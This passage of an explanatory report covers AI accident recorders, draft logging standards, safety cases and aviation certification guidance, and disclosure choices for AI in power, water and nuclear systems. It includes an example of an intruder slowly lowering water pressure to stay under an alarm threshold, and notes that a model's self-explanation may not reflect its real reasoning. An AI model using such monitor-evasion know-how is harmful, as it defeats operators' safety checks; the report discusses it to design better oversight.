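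1. The DSSAD makes an entry when the driver turns the automated system on.
2. It makes another at each event on a fixed list. The list includes a request for the driver to take over, the driver overriding the system, an emergency manoeuvre, an automatic stop, a severe failure, a detected collision and the triggering of the EDR.
3. Each entry gives the type of event, the reason where the regulation calls for one, and the date and time. An investigator must also be able to identify the software version.
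4. When the memory is full, the oldest entries go first. A note to the regulation equates 2,500 entries with six months of use.
5. After a crash, an investigator can read the entries through a standard interface, even if the car has lost its main power supply.

Suppose the entries show a request to take over at 14:03:10, the start of an automatic stop at 14:03:21 and a collision at 14:03:23. An investigator could conclude that the system was driving and that the driver had not taken over in the 11 seconds after the request. The entries would not show what was on the road or whether the software should have issued the request sooner, and the investigator would have to get the speed from the EDR.

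Timestamps need only be accurate to within a second, and a car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres in that time. The regulation requires entries with the same timestamp to show their order, so the DSSAD still records the order of events. But the one-second tolerance makes it harder to match those events to roadside camera footage or a phone record.

The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles covers driverless taxis, which Regulation 157 does not, and adds entries for messages between the car and a remote operator. In January 2026, the UN's working party on automated vehicles approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving systems and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. The draft calls for a DSSAD, a safety case, a company safety management system, and monitoring and reporting once the cars are on the road. New UN regulations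 take effect at least six months after the UN notifies member countries, so as of December 2026 this one does not yet bind any carmaker.

### The ethical black box

In 2017, Alan Winfield, who helped draft IEEE 7001, and Marina Jirotka made a more ambitious proposal, that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. They called it an ethical black box. In a 2022 paper with two colleagues, they set out a draft open standard for ethical black boxes in social robots.

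1. The robot's controller sends a stream of data to the recorder while the robot is working.
2. The recorder adds the date and time.
3. It stores sensor readings, commands to the motors and the robot's decisions, with the reason for a decision if the robot can supply one.
4. New data eventually replace the oldest.
5. After an accident, investigators combine the record with witnesses' accounts.

| | Event data recorder | DSSAD, Regulation 157 | Ethical black box |
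|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An impact or an airbag | Each event on a fixed list | None; it records continuously |
| Fields | Speed, pedals, seat belts, airbags | Event, reason, time, software version | Sensors, commands, decisions, reasons |
| Duration | Seconds | Months of short entries | As long as the memory lasts |
| Access | In the US, the owner controls the data, with exceptions such as court orders; in the EU, authorities get anonymised data for research | National law decides | Accident investigators; no law requires the device |

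The school-bus case shows how these recorders differ. Without a collision, an EDR would save nothing. A DSSAD of the Regulation 157 type would confirm that the automated system was on, which was not in dispute. Only the ethical black box is meant to record whether the car detected the stop arm. But it is still a proposal, and a robot toy produces far less data than a car with several cameras.

### Why many recorders keep only a few seconds

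Suppose a car has 200 signals, such as wheel speeds and brake pressure, and records each one 100 times a second using 4 bytes:

200 × 100 × 4 bytes = 80,000 bytes a second, or 288 MB an hour

Eight cameras, each compressed to 5 megabits a second, produce much more:

8 × 5 Mbit/s = 40 Mbit/s = 5 MB a second, or 18 GB an hour

A taxi that runs 20 hours a day would therefore create about 366 GB of data daily. Under these assumptions, a fleet of 2,895 vehicles, the number of Waymo vehicles in NHTSA's inquiry, would create more than a million GB a day. The company would have to move this data off the cars, store it and protect it, although almost all of it would show uneventful driving.

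Saving only the 20 seconds before a trigger and the 10 seconds after it takes about 152 MB, video included. This makes triggers attractive, but it loses several kinds of evidence:

- Causes that began earlier. Dirt may have covered a camera 20 minutes before the crash.
- Events that never reach the trigger, including near misses and illegal passes.
- Ordinary driving. An investigator can't tell whether the car made the same mistake a hundred times before without hitting anyone.

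Video takes up more than 60 times as much space as the signals, so one possible compromise is to keep the signals for longer. A taxi could store all its signals for 30 days in about 173 GB, and save video around a wide range of triggers such as hard braking, a remote worker's intervention or disagreement between two sensors. Keeping two days of complete video would take another 720 GB, but the company could then retrieve the images if a school reported a violation the next morning.

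Saving storage space is a weak reason for a hospital to limit its records of a model's decisions. If a sepsis model uses 100 inputs of 4 bytes each and calculates 96 scores a day for each patient, a hospital with 500 patients would produce about 19 MB of data a day, or 7 GB a year. Privacy is a better reason to limit what a hospital keeps and for how long.

### The draft European logging standard

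Article 12 of the AI Act leaves most of a log's contents open and lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German electrical engineering association, these fields are the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. The Act has no such list for other systems, such as those that advise grid operators or predict sepsis. The draft standard prEN 18229-1 is supposed to help providers of these systems draw up their own.

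CEN-CENELEC's draft of May 2026 defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, and a note adds that an expected change that does not happen also counts. This matters when, for example, a blood count is due within an hour and never arrives. A log that records only arrivals will show nothing unusual, and a reviewer may not realise that the sepsis model ran without the result.

The provider has to choose events that serve the purposes in Article 12. For the sepsis model, they might include these:

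| Purpose | Possible event to log |
|---|---|
| Analysing hazardous situations | Each score with its inputs; a blood count that fails to arrive on time |
| Detecting a possible substantial modification | A hospital refits the model to its own patients |
| Monitoring the product after sale | The share of alerts that prove right falls below a set level |
| Helping the hospital monitor its use | Nobody opens an alert within 30 minutes |

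The provider must also decide how much traceability the system needs. For each hazardous situation it has identified, it answers questions from a table, beginning with whether the harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must arrange for the logs to last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This could be much longer than the six months for which the Act generally requires providers and deployers to keep logs, since a tumour that software missed on a scan may not come to light for years.

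Other clauses cover storage, log protection, privacy, and the required contents of the technical documentation and instructions for use. DIN's contents list for the German edition also includes a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. Reassessment is sensible because a hospital may find in its first month with a system that nurses routinely dismiss alerts at shift change, and that nobody had thought to log the dismissals.

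The draft's definition of traceability under Article 12 is narrower than an accident investigator would like. It means being able to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A car could pass both checks and still hit someone because of a fault in the marketed version. The requirement to log events that help analyse hazardous situations goes further, but how far depends on whether the provider foresaw the hazard.

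### What ISO/IEC 24970 adds

The European draft relies on the international logging standard for much of the technical detail. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the version sent to national bodies for a vote in November 2025, describes a log entry as typically having a time, a source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. The source can be a component, a user or an outside observer, so a reader can tell a sensor reading from a comment someone added later.

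This version recommends timestamps with accuracy suited to the event and the system's purpose. Entries should also follow the order of events where feasible. A provider can vary how often it records inputs, for example by recording more often during a cyberattack.

Three kinds of event can trigger recording: a problem or anomaly in the system's operation, such as a software error or an unusual input; a warning from automated monitoring, such as one about a drop in the model's performance; or an action by the people overseeing the system. VDE's summary of what must be recorded puts most emphasis on errors, including the error code, any retries, fallback measures and whether the system notified the user.

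This emphasis fits conventional software better than learned models. When the sepsis model gives a score of 8 to a patient who is developing sepsis, no component has failed and there is no error code. The same is true when a car confidently predicts a bus will leave. Providers should therefore log ordinary outputs too. The draft allows this, because it requires providers to choose which events to log according to risk.

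The documentation duties may be the most useful part. A provider must, as applicable, justify its criteria for logging, the precision of its timestamps and any limits due to memory or privacy, and specify what the system does if the log fills up. A notified body could ask why a recorder keeps 30 seconds instead of 30 minutes, and the provider would need a written answer.

### The stage of both texts

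The enquiry on prEN 18229-1 is over, but CEN-CENELEC warns on the draft's cover that nobody may refer to it as a European Standard. A catalogue entry lists the standard's publication date as 30 May 2027. If the committee meets that date, the Commission will have about six months to review and cite it before the duties for Annex III systems begin.

ISO/IEC 24970 is further along, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists it as a final draft. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed both logging texts as under development in July. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German adoption project, has ISO/IEC 24970:2026 in its title, but pairs it with a European text whose prefix marks a final draft, so the year in the title doesn't prove that ISO has published the standard.

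The same data sheet shows that a draft can fail a vote and still be published, as the quality-management standard did when it failed its enquiry in January and came out by July as EN 18286:2026. The logging draft depends on that standard, on ISO/IEC 24970 and on prEN 18228, a risk-management standard that was also unfinished in July. A change to any of these could alter what a provider must record.

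### Privacy, tampering and custody

Records that help an investigator can intrude on other people's privacy. Cameras on a taxi film thousands of people who have nothing to do with an accident, and a hospital log can show how quickly each nurse responds to alerts. ISO/IEC's draft requires organisations to identify their privacy requirements and lists removing identifying details as a step that logging can include.

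Removing too much personal data from a record can destroy evidence. Blurring a pedestrian's face hides which way she was looking. If a hospital deletes staff names, a reviewer can't tell whether one nurse saw three alerts or three nurses saw one each. Replacing each name with a code, and giving the key to someone outside the ward's management, keeps that distinction. Limiting how long records are kept also helps protect privacy. German road traffic law requires automated cars to store the time and position whenever control passes between driver and system. It generally requires deletion after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident.

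Tampering needs a different remedy. One common method links the entries with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data and that changes if the data change:

hashᵢ = H(hashᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

In a hash-chained log, altering entry 500 changes its hash and every later one. But a company that controls the whole log could alter the entry and recalculate those hashes. To guard against this, it can send the latest hash to an outside body every hour. The hash reveals nothing about patients or passengers, but it lets the outside body detect any later rewriting. The outside body could not detect an event that the system never logged, or a sensor reading that was wrong from the start.

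Who holds the log may matter more than how it is cryptographically protected, since the holder is often the organisation under investigation. A taxi company has its cars' data, and a hospital and its software supplier may each have only part of the record. Under the AI Act, providers and deployers each keep the logs under their own control. According to VDE, the international draft lets third parties see logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. These conditions are reasonable for a commercial partner, but an accident investigator needs a legal power to obtain the data without the company's consent.

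American rules require carmakers to make a tool available for reading their EDRs, so police and independent experts can read the data without relying on the manufacturer's account of it. This requirement deserves copying for AI systems. Public authorities that buy them could ask for the same in their contracts, along with a duty to preserve all logs as soon as anyone reports an injury.

### Whether a logged reason is the cause

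Suppose the car's log contains the entry "Proceeded because bus about to leave". What this proves depends on how the software produced it.

In a program with written rules, the log entry may come from the step that chose the action. Suppose the rule is "proceed when the predicted chance of the bus leaving exceeds 90%". If the log records the rule's number and the prediction of 94%, an investigator can identify the immediate cause of the action. If a neural network made the prediction, the investigator still doesn't know why it arrived at 94%.

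A post-hoc explanation, or a language model's account of its own choice, is itself an output and may not accurately describe how the system reached its decision. It is still worth storing if staff saw it at the time, because it helps explain what they did.

The reasons recorded in a DSSAD can also be wrong. An entry might give "driver unavailable" as the reason for a takeover request, but that is the output of the driver-monitoring system, which may have misclassified sunglasses as closed eyes. Without the camera image, an investigator could wrongly blame an attentive driver.

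ISO/IEC's draft lists decisions, which are choices or actions the system took, separately from annotations, which are notes that a person or program adds to interpret those decisions. A provider could log the 94% prediction and the command to proceed as decisions, and any generated sentence as an annotation that names the program that wrote it.

Engineers can then test the stated reason by replaying the decision, provided the software version and images were stored along with it. They run that version on the images, lower the prediction to 50% and see whether the car still moves off. If it does, the stated reason was not necessary for the decision. Engineers should repeat the test many times, since the result may vary slightly between runs because complex driving software can depend on the exact timing of its calculations.

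## Giving certifiers evidence about a learned component

A certifier, unlike an accident investigator, has to decide whether a system is safe enough before it is used, including in situations that nobody has yet seen it handle. Certifiers have well-tested methods for this with conventional software, but many of them don't work when part of the system is a learned model.

### Why line-by-line tracing fails

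The method is strictest for aircraft software. Under DO-178C, the standard that American and European authorities both accept, developers write down what the software must do, break each requirement into smaller ones, and link every one to the code that implements it. A certifier can then ask which lines meet a requirement and why a particular line is there. The developers test each requirement and measure how much of the code the tests ran. Code that no test reached may be unnecessary or point to a missing requirement.

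Some automatic brakes rely on a camera system that detects pedestrians. A certifier can trace the requirement "brake when a detected pedestrian is closer than the stopping distance" to a readable line of code, but can trace "detect a pedestrian in the road" only to the fitted weights of a neural network.

Measuring coverage doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so one test can produce 100% coverage. The detector would reach that score with a single photograph, which would reveal almost nothing about how it handles the next one. Testing the original model is also not enough, because the model may behave slightly differently once engineers move it from the powerful computers used for training to the small one in the vehicle.

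### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

A safety case, also called an assurance case, gives certifiers another way to connect a requirement to evidence. It is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which applies the method to a digital model of British airspace, describes its main parts: first a goal claim, then the context that limits it, strategies that divide the argument into strands, and the assumptions and justifications behind them.

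Suppose a company wants its detector to trigger the brakes of a driverless shuttle. The goal claim is that the detector is safe enough for this purpose. The context is one city's streets, in daylight without fog or snow, at up to 30 km/h. A short version of the case, with invented figures, might look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most 1 in 10,000 pedestrians while there is still time to brake | The test sample resembles the people and streets the shuttle will meet | 30,000 independent encounters, none used in training, with no misses |
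| No group of pedestrians faces a much higher risk | A good average can hide poor results for a small group | Separate results for children, wheelchair users and people carrying large objects, with the number of cases |
| The shuttle stops when conditions fall outside the permitted range | The test results do not apply to fog or darkness | Tests of the visibility monitor, including with a dirty lens |
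| One missed detection seldom causes a collision | A separate laser sensor, or lidar, stops the shuttle for any solid object | Tests with the camera switched off, and an analysis of what could blind both sensors |
| The shuttle runs the same model that the company tested | Shrinking the model for the vehicle's computer can change its results | The test images run again on that computer |

The figure of 30,000 comes from the chance of seeing no misses in n independent encounters, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true miss rate is p. This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, which is 30,000 for a miss rate of 1 in 10,000. A single miss would raise the number required for the same confidence to about 47,000.

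A certifier can challenge this case one piece at a time. If the 30,000 encounters came from filming 500 people 60 times each, they are not independent and the first claim fails. The case also assumes that the city will stay roughly as it was during the tests, so the company would need to test again if electric scooters became common. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, consider such cases suitable for AI but warn that assessors need a common template and vocabulary to challenge the logic, and that these will take time to develop.

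### What EASA wants pilots and engineers to know

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that can act by themselves under full human oversight (Level 2). It is guidance, but according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA already applies it to individual projects through special conditions.

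In place of line-by-line tracing, EASA proposes "learning assurance". The developer has to define the conditions in which the model must work (the operational design domain). The developer then has to show that the data represent those conditions and that the trained model performs well on new data. EASA considers this a prerequisite for explainability. It separates the explanations people need during a flight from those needed before and after it.

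| | Pilots, air traffic controllers and other end users | Engineers, certifiers and investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To judge whether an output is appropriate and act on it | To find errors and bias, check for unintended behaviour, and reconstruct accidents |
| Content | Possible items include the system's goal, the factors it weighed, its data sources and any trade-offs | How inputs lead to outputs, for the whole model or a single result, and the explanation methods used |
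| Detail | Suited to the task, the user's expertise and the time available, with more on request | Very detailed |
| Warnings | Unsafe operating conditions, with training in how to respond | A measure of confidence in each output, and monitors that check whether inputs, outputs and confidence stay within set limits |
| Records | None required for this purpose | Enough to reconstruct the inputs, the outputs and the system's interaction with the user |

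For pilots, the timing of an explanation matters as much as its content. A system that can lower the landing gear should tell the crew before doing so, because the gear changes how the aircraft performs. In an emergency, the explanation can come afterwards, when someone has time to read it. A system that only highlights nearby traffic on a display needs no explanation beyond what existing cockpit design rules require.

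The guidance is weakest on whether explanations are true. One objective requires the developer to ensure that each explanation shown to a user is valid. The paper suggests how to demonstrate that several neighbouring objectives have been met, but not this one. It mentions heat maps and similar methods for engineers, but only as illustrations. A developer could fill this gap with the weight and removal tests used to check whether explanations are faithful, and a certifier would be wise to ask for the results.

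EASA has begun turning the guidance into rules, because the AI Act's high-risk requirements can apply to aircraft only through aviation law. It published the first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the public had three months to comment. A second proposal is meant to connect the general requirements to existing aviation regulations.

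In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that, under the proposal, operators must understand a system's limits well enough to intervene safely, and organisations must keep traceable records for oversight and investigations. The proposal would also limit how critical an AI system's task can be and prohibit safety-related systems from learning while in service. EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3, where the user may supervise remotely or be absent.

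### The joint aviation standard

The standards bodies SAE International in the US and EUROCAE in Europe are drafting a shared standard for machine learning in aviation, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot and a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives 31 December 2026 for the standard and mid-2027 for the supporting information and worked examples. Early users may therefore have to apply the standard for six months without official examples.

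The August 2025 draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples before entering service and do not change afterwards. Aircraft software is graded from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level D, where the effects would be minor. The draft covers software no more critical than level C, and EASA's concept paper sets the same limit for now. Air traffic software has its own four levels, and the draft extends to the second most critical, which EASA's paper initially rules out. A company could therefore follow the standard and still find that EASA will not consider its product.

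The standard also does not cover human factors. It should help developers produce evidence for engineers and certifiers, but developers will need EASA's guidance on what to show a pilot.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) objects more broadly that the draft concentrates on how companies develop a model and gives too little attention to testing the finished one. The FAA wants evidence about the deployed system, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover every valid input. The objection is reasonable, since a company could follow an excellent process and still produce a detector that misses people when the sun is low.

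### Standards for road vehicles

Carmakers can use several overlapping documents. ISO 26262, the established standard on functional safety, deals with faults such as a broken camera cable. But a pedestrian detector can fail even when every part is working, and newer documents address such failures.

| Document | What it calls for | Example for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448:2022 | A search for conditions that make a fault-free system behave dangerously, and a way of dealing with scenarios nobody has yet identified | Low sun behind a pedestrian |
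| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | A safety analysis of the AI's errors and their causes, requirements for the data, and monitoring in use | Too few training images with low sun |
| UL 4600, first published in 2020 | A safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle, with independent assessment but no set pass mark for performance | An argument that covers the brakes, maintenance and remote staff as well as the detector |
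| AMLAS, from the University of York | A safety argument for the learned component, built in six stages from its scope to its deployment | The table of claims above, with evidence from each stage |

ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as a safety-related property and describes how a hazard develops. In the detector's case, the triggering condition is low sun, which exposes a weakness caused by having too few low-sun images in the training data. The model wrongly reports an empty road, and the shuttle fails to brake. Engineers can intervene at each step, for example by adding low-sun images or preventing the shuttle from driving towards a low sun.

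### Which explanations suit which standard

In June 2026, Priyadershi and three colleagues at NVIDIA, which develops automated-driving systems, published a study of the explanations that these documents call for. They examined ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS, but not UL 4600. They picked out clauses that explicitly or implicitly call for explanatory evidence and assigned each to a stage of a vehicle's development and use. They derived 19 criteria, such as whether an explanation traces a causal path from an input condition to dangerous behaviour.

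The researchers also classified each demand as "hard", "soft" or a "gap". The names suggest binding requirements, weaker expectations and matters that the documents leave open, but the paper does not define the classes or report how many demands fell into each, so a carmaker cannot tell from it which of the 19 criteria a certifier could insist on.

They next scored six kinds of explanation by whether the type of output could meet each criterion at all, however well engineers built it.

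| Type of explanation | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model, a diagram of causes and effects with estimated strengths | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Reasons that the driving model writes itself | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Heat map (Grad-CAM) | 2 | 3 | 14 |

For each stage, they gave two points for a criterion met and one for a criterion partly met, and compared the best causal method with the best of the others:

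gap = (best causal score − best other score) / (2 × number of criteria)

On the four criteria for identifying hazards, causal methods scored 8 and non-causal methods scored 3, a gap of 62.5%. The gap was 50% for both managing data and investigating incidents. Causal methods had no advantage at the other four stages, which include verification and monitoring on the road. The researchers conclude that the three stages with a gap need causal explanations, which were absent from both surveys of driving research they consulted.

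A trial on 1,996 real driving clips shows that a good score guarantees little. The team altered the images in seven ways, such as adding fog or changing the brightness, and recorded how far the planned path moved. Under the team's main statistical setting, the fitted causal model linked only three of the seven alterations to the change in path. It did no better than chance at diagnosing causes from the system's later signals. In one clip, a brightness change moved the path by 32 metres, yet SHAP ranked brightness eighth among the possible reasons.

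Simply comparing the altered clips with the originals showed an effect for all seven. The paper treats this comparison as useful for screening but short of causal evidence. However, the researchers made the alterations themselves, so the comparison was close to a controlled experiment, and a certifier could reasonably find it more convincing than the fitted diagram.

Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that other readings of the standards would favour causal methods less. Where a document calls for causes, they took it to mean a prediction of what would happen if someone changed one factor, although an engineer might accept any well-reasoned account. Five of the 19 criteria are their own formal versions of what the clauses imply. They also did the scoring themselves, and outside raters have yet to check it. They tested only three of the six methods, on one NVIDIA driving model.

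### Inspection or testing

Certifiers disagree more about whether tests of a model can ever be enough than about whether to test it. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. *Explainable AI* (2026) similarly argues that certifiers who rely on performance alone learn too little about unknown biases, the ways a system can fail, and the conditions in which its results hold.

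Inspecting the detector can reveal a flaw that testing misses. Suppose nearly everyone in the training and test images was on a zebra crossing, and the network learned to respond partly to the stripes. It would pass the test because the stripes are in the test images too. An engineer who saw stripes highlighted on heat maps could test the detector on footage of people on plain asphalt and discover the problem.

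But inspection can't establish how often the detector misses people. Even if 500 heat maps all highlight a person, the miss rate could still be 1 in 1,000, and the maps may not accurately show what the detector relied on. Bisconti and Galisai observe that for many AI systems, nobody can explain how the system works in a way that engineers would accept as proof of safety. They conclude that the evidence has to come from tests, statistics and structured arguments.

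If only 1% of the 30,000 encounters took place in low sun, even a perfect result on those 300 cannot support a claim better than 1 miss in 100 for that condition. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes EASA's suggestion of dividing the operating conditions into small boxes and checking each one. Splitting 12 conditions into five bands each would produce about 244 million boxes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that no finite set of tests can certify correct behaviour across every input in a large range.

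Mathematical proof can sometimes cover cases that tests cannot. The same paper describes Reluplex, a program that proved ten properties of early neural networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Those networks had only a few numerical inputs, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft. Proof is far harder for a pedestrian detector because it has millions of pixels as inputs and nobody can write an exact rule for which arrangements of pixels show a person.

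The company could instead restrict when and where the shuttle drives. It could easily enforce a ban on driving towards a low sun with a clock, a map and a light sensor. A ban on meeting pedestrians unlike those in the training data would be hard to enforce, because recognising them is nearly as hard as the original task.

A separate monitor helps more, provided its failures are unrelated to those of the component it checks. Suppose a camera misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 and a lidar misses 1 in 1,000. If the misses are unrelated, both sensors fail together once in 10 million encounters. Now suppose that fog is present in 1% of encounters and causes all the misses, so that in fog the camera misses 1 in 100 and the lidar 1 in 10. Each sensor's overall rate is unchanged, but even if their misses in fog are otherwise unrelated, they now fail together once in 100,000 encounters. A certifier who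 saw only the overall rates and assumed the misses were unrelated would underestimate the risk of joint failure by a factor of 100.

Certifiers should therefore rely mainly on tests, operating limits and monitors, because only these can show how often people would be in danger. Inspection is still worth requiring because it helps identify what to test. Someone has to suspect that the zebra crossings or the fog matter before anyone can measure their effect. EASA's guidance combines the approaches in much this way, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the guidance expects extra safety measures where full insight into a model is impossible. For the most critical functions, however, EASA does not yet consider any of this evidence sufficient.

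### What certifiers have accepted so far

The best-documented case in aviation is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes. Collins chose a low-risk function, at level D, in which the pilot makes every decision. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and test results. The FAA then approved a paper setting out how Collins could show that the network complied with existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, do not mention explanations of individual recommendations among the evidence Collins supplied.

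This case is also easier than the pedestrian detector because the network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, and engineers can compare the two on as many simulated flights as they like. No conventional algorithm reliably recognises pedestrians, so people have to label the test images.

In Europe, EASA's AI programme manager said in October 2024 that the agency's framework would allow a first Level 1 certification in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). In a summary of its work given to Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026, EASA (2026) listed guidance, research and proposed rules but no approved product.

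An aircraft maker needs the FAA's agreement even for a network that only suggests an altitude to a pilot. Other sectors have accepted more risk on less evidence. Many AI medical devices have reached the US market with no clinical study in their public summaries, and a company can put a learned pedestrian detector into a driverless taxi in the US without first getting federal approval of its safety case.

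## Deciding what to withhold in power, water and nuclear systems

In power, water and nuclear facilities, the details that let a regulator check an AI system, such as its alarm thresholds and the sensors it depends on, can also help someone attack it. A certifier's request for more evidence can therefore create a new danger, which it usually doesn't in other fields. The companies that run these facilities have to decide who should see each detail.

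### What AI does in infrastructure today

Operational technology (OT) means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, switches and reactors. CISA, the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight other agencies from seven countries. The document describes how companies use AI in OT. They mostly use predictive models close to the equipment and large language models in the business offices, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

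| Use | What the AI does | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Predicts demand or changes in the grid's frequency | Planners use the figure |
| Fault detection | Looks for early signs that a generator or pump is failing | Staff inspect the equipment |
| Advice | Recommends an action, such as a switching plan | An operator accepts or rejects it |
| Limited automatic control | Balances loads or keeps equipment in a safe state, using a small model inside a local controller | The controller acts immediately |

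Few published accounts name the company or plant. In electricity, the clearest examples are still TenneT's GridOptions and the Californian pilot that uses a language model for maintenance requests. Named examples in water supply are hard to find. In nuclear power, Public Utilities Fortnightly's *How Applied AI is Extending Nuclear Plant Operations and Capacity* (2026) describes a team using AI to review component inspection data during a maintenance shutdown. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, found only limited examples of AI in operational use at nuclear sites, particularly for safety-related work.

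CISA distinguishes passive systems from active ones. A passive system makes recommendations, which staff can put through the company's normal procedure for approving changes. An active system influences the equipment directly, so a problem can escalate before anyone notices.

An AI system meant only to advise can also end up in control without anyone planning it. ONR examined a proposal to have AI sort radiographs of welds into those it cleared and those with an unacceptable defect. A radiographer would review every film the AI marked as defective but check the cleared films only periodically. Suppose 100 of 10,000 films show a defect and the AI clears five of them by mistake. If the radiographer checks a random 2% of the cleared films, the chance of seeing any of the five is about 10%. The AI would in effect make the decision for most cleared films, so the plant would need other checks for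 leaks.

### How a detail can help an attacker

Suppose a water company's software raises an alarm when pressure in a main falls by more than 5% in an hour. An intruder who knows this can lower the pressure by 4% an hour, and after five hours it will have fallen by about 18% (0.96⁵ ≈ 0.82) without an alarm. An intruder who knows only that the company monitors pressure might set off the alarm at the first attempt. But a regulator who saw the 5% rule could spot the weakness and ask for a second alarm based on the total fall since midnight.

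Security engineers generally prefer systems that stay secure even if an attacker knows how they work. In cryptography, for example, the method is usually public and only the key is secret. This is harder in infrastructure, because a company can replace a leaked password in minutes but can't quickly change where its cables run or how much current they can carry. CISA warns that network diagrams, equipment inventories and logic diagrams have lasting value to attackers.

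Measurements of voltage, pressure or flow usually lose their value sooner. However, according to CISA, a model trained on them may retain some of that information. A grid company that keeps its measurements secret but gives the trained model to an outside supplier may therefore reveal more than it intended.

### A disclosure table for the grid adviser

The table applies these considerations to a tool like GridOptions and assumes a separate company supplies the software. "Regulator" means any authority with the legal power to inspect the tool.

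| Item | Control room | Regulator | Supplier | Public | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's purpose, and who makes the final decision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Households can't choose another grid, and this tells an attacker little |
| General method, including what the tool penalises | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Outside experts may find flaws |
| Substations covered | Yes | Yes | Yes | Number and region | Names would show which sites depend on the tool |
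| Grid model and line limits | Yes | Yes, on the company's premises | Only what maintenance requires | No | An attacker could use them for years |
| Tomorrow's forecasts and plans | Yes | On request | No | Summaries, after a delay | They show when the grid will have least capacity to spare |
| Expected load on each line under each plan | Yes | Samples | Samples without site names | No | Operators cannot check a plan without it |
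| Test results and error rates | Yes | In full | In full | Totals | Results for each site could reveal weak points |
| Conditions in which the tool fails | Immediately | Immediately | Immediately | After a fix | An attacker could create those conditions |
| Software components and outside connections | Security staff only | Yes | Yes | No | The company needs the list to find vulnerable parts |

TenneT's staff have already published much of what the table makes public, including the search method and the number of substations in the first version. An outsider can learn from this how the tool compares plans, but not which plan the operators will use tomorrow.

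The hardest decision is who should be told about the conditions under which a tool fails. If the tool gives bad plans whenever it loses its weather data, an attacker who learned this would know what to disconnect. But if only one company knows, other users of the same product remain exposed. The supplier should therefore warn all its customers and their regulators privately, then publish a description once those customers have installed a fix.

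Suppliers also need less access than they often request. CISA prefers that the plant send out selected data, so that the AI system has no permanent connection into the control network. It also advises companies to ask whether a product can run on their premises and whether they can turn off its AI features.

### What official guidance asks for

The table compares CISA's principles with two documents on nuclear power. The first is *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC). The second is ONR's 2026 report.

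| Document | Explanation | Supplier disclosure | Human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners | Ask for outputs that come with a clear account of how the system decided; explore interpretable models where possible | Use contracts to obtain details of AI features, software components, where models run, and any sign that the AI may give bad advice | Limit active control by AI unless a person is involved; language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions |
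| Three nuclear regulators | Consider displays of uncertainty and alarms for questionable performance | Consider the risks of outside AI products; document safety so that users, developers and regulators can all understand it | Settle how a person monitors the AI, takes control and hands it back |
| ONR, 2026 | Tell users what the AI is doing, what its limits are and when to intervene | Arrange for suppliers to provide evidence and traceable updates | Define which decisions belong to people and which to the AI |

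None of these documents is binding. CISA describes every action in its principles as voluntary, the joint nuclear paper says it is neither a requirement nor guidance, and ONR's report is not a formal regulatory position. Nuclear companies must still meet their licence conditions, whatever technology they use.

CISA says it is an open question whether current explanation tools are good enough for operational technology. It also suggests training staff to check the AI against an independent source, such as another sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. This can catch a faulty sensor reading, which even an accurate explanation of the AI's decision would not reveal.

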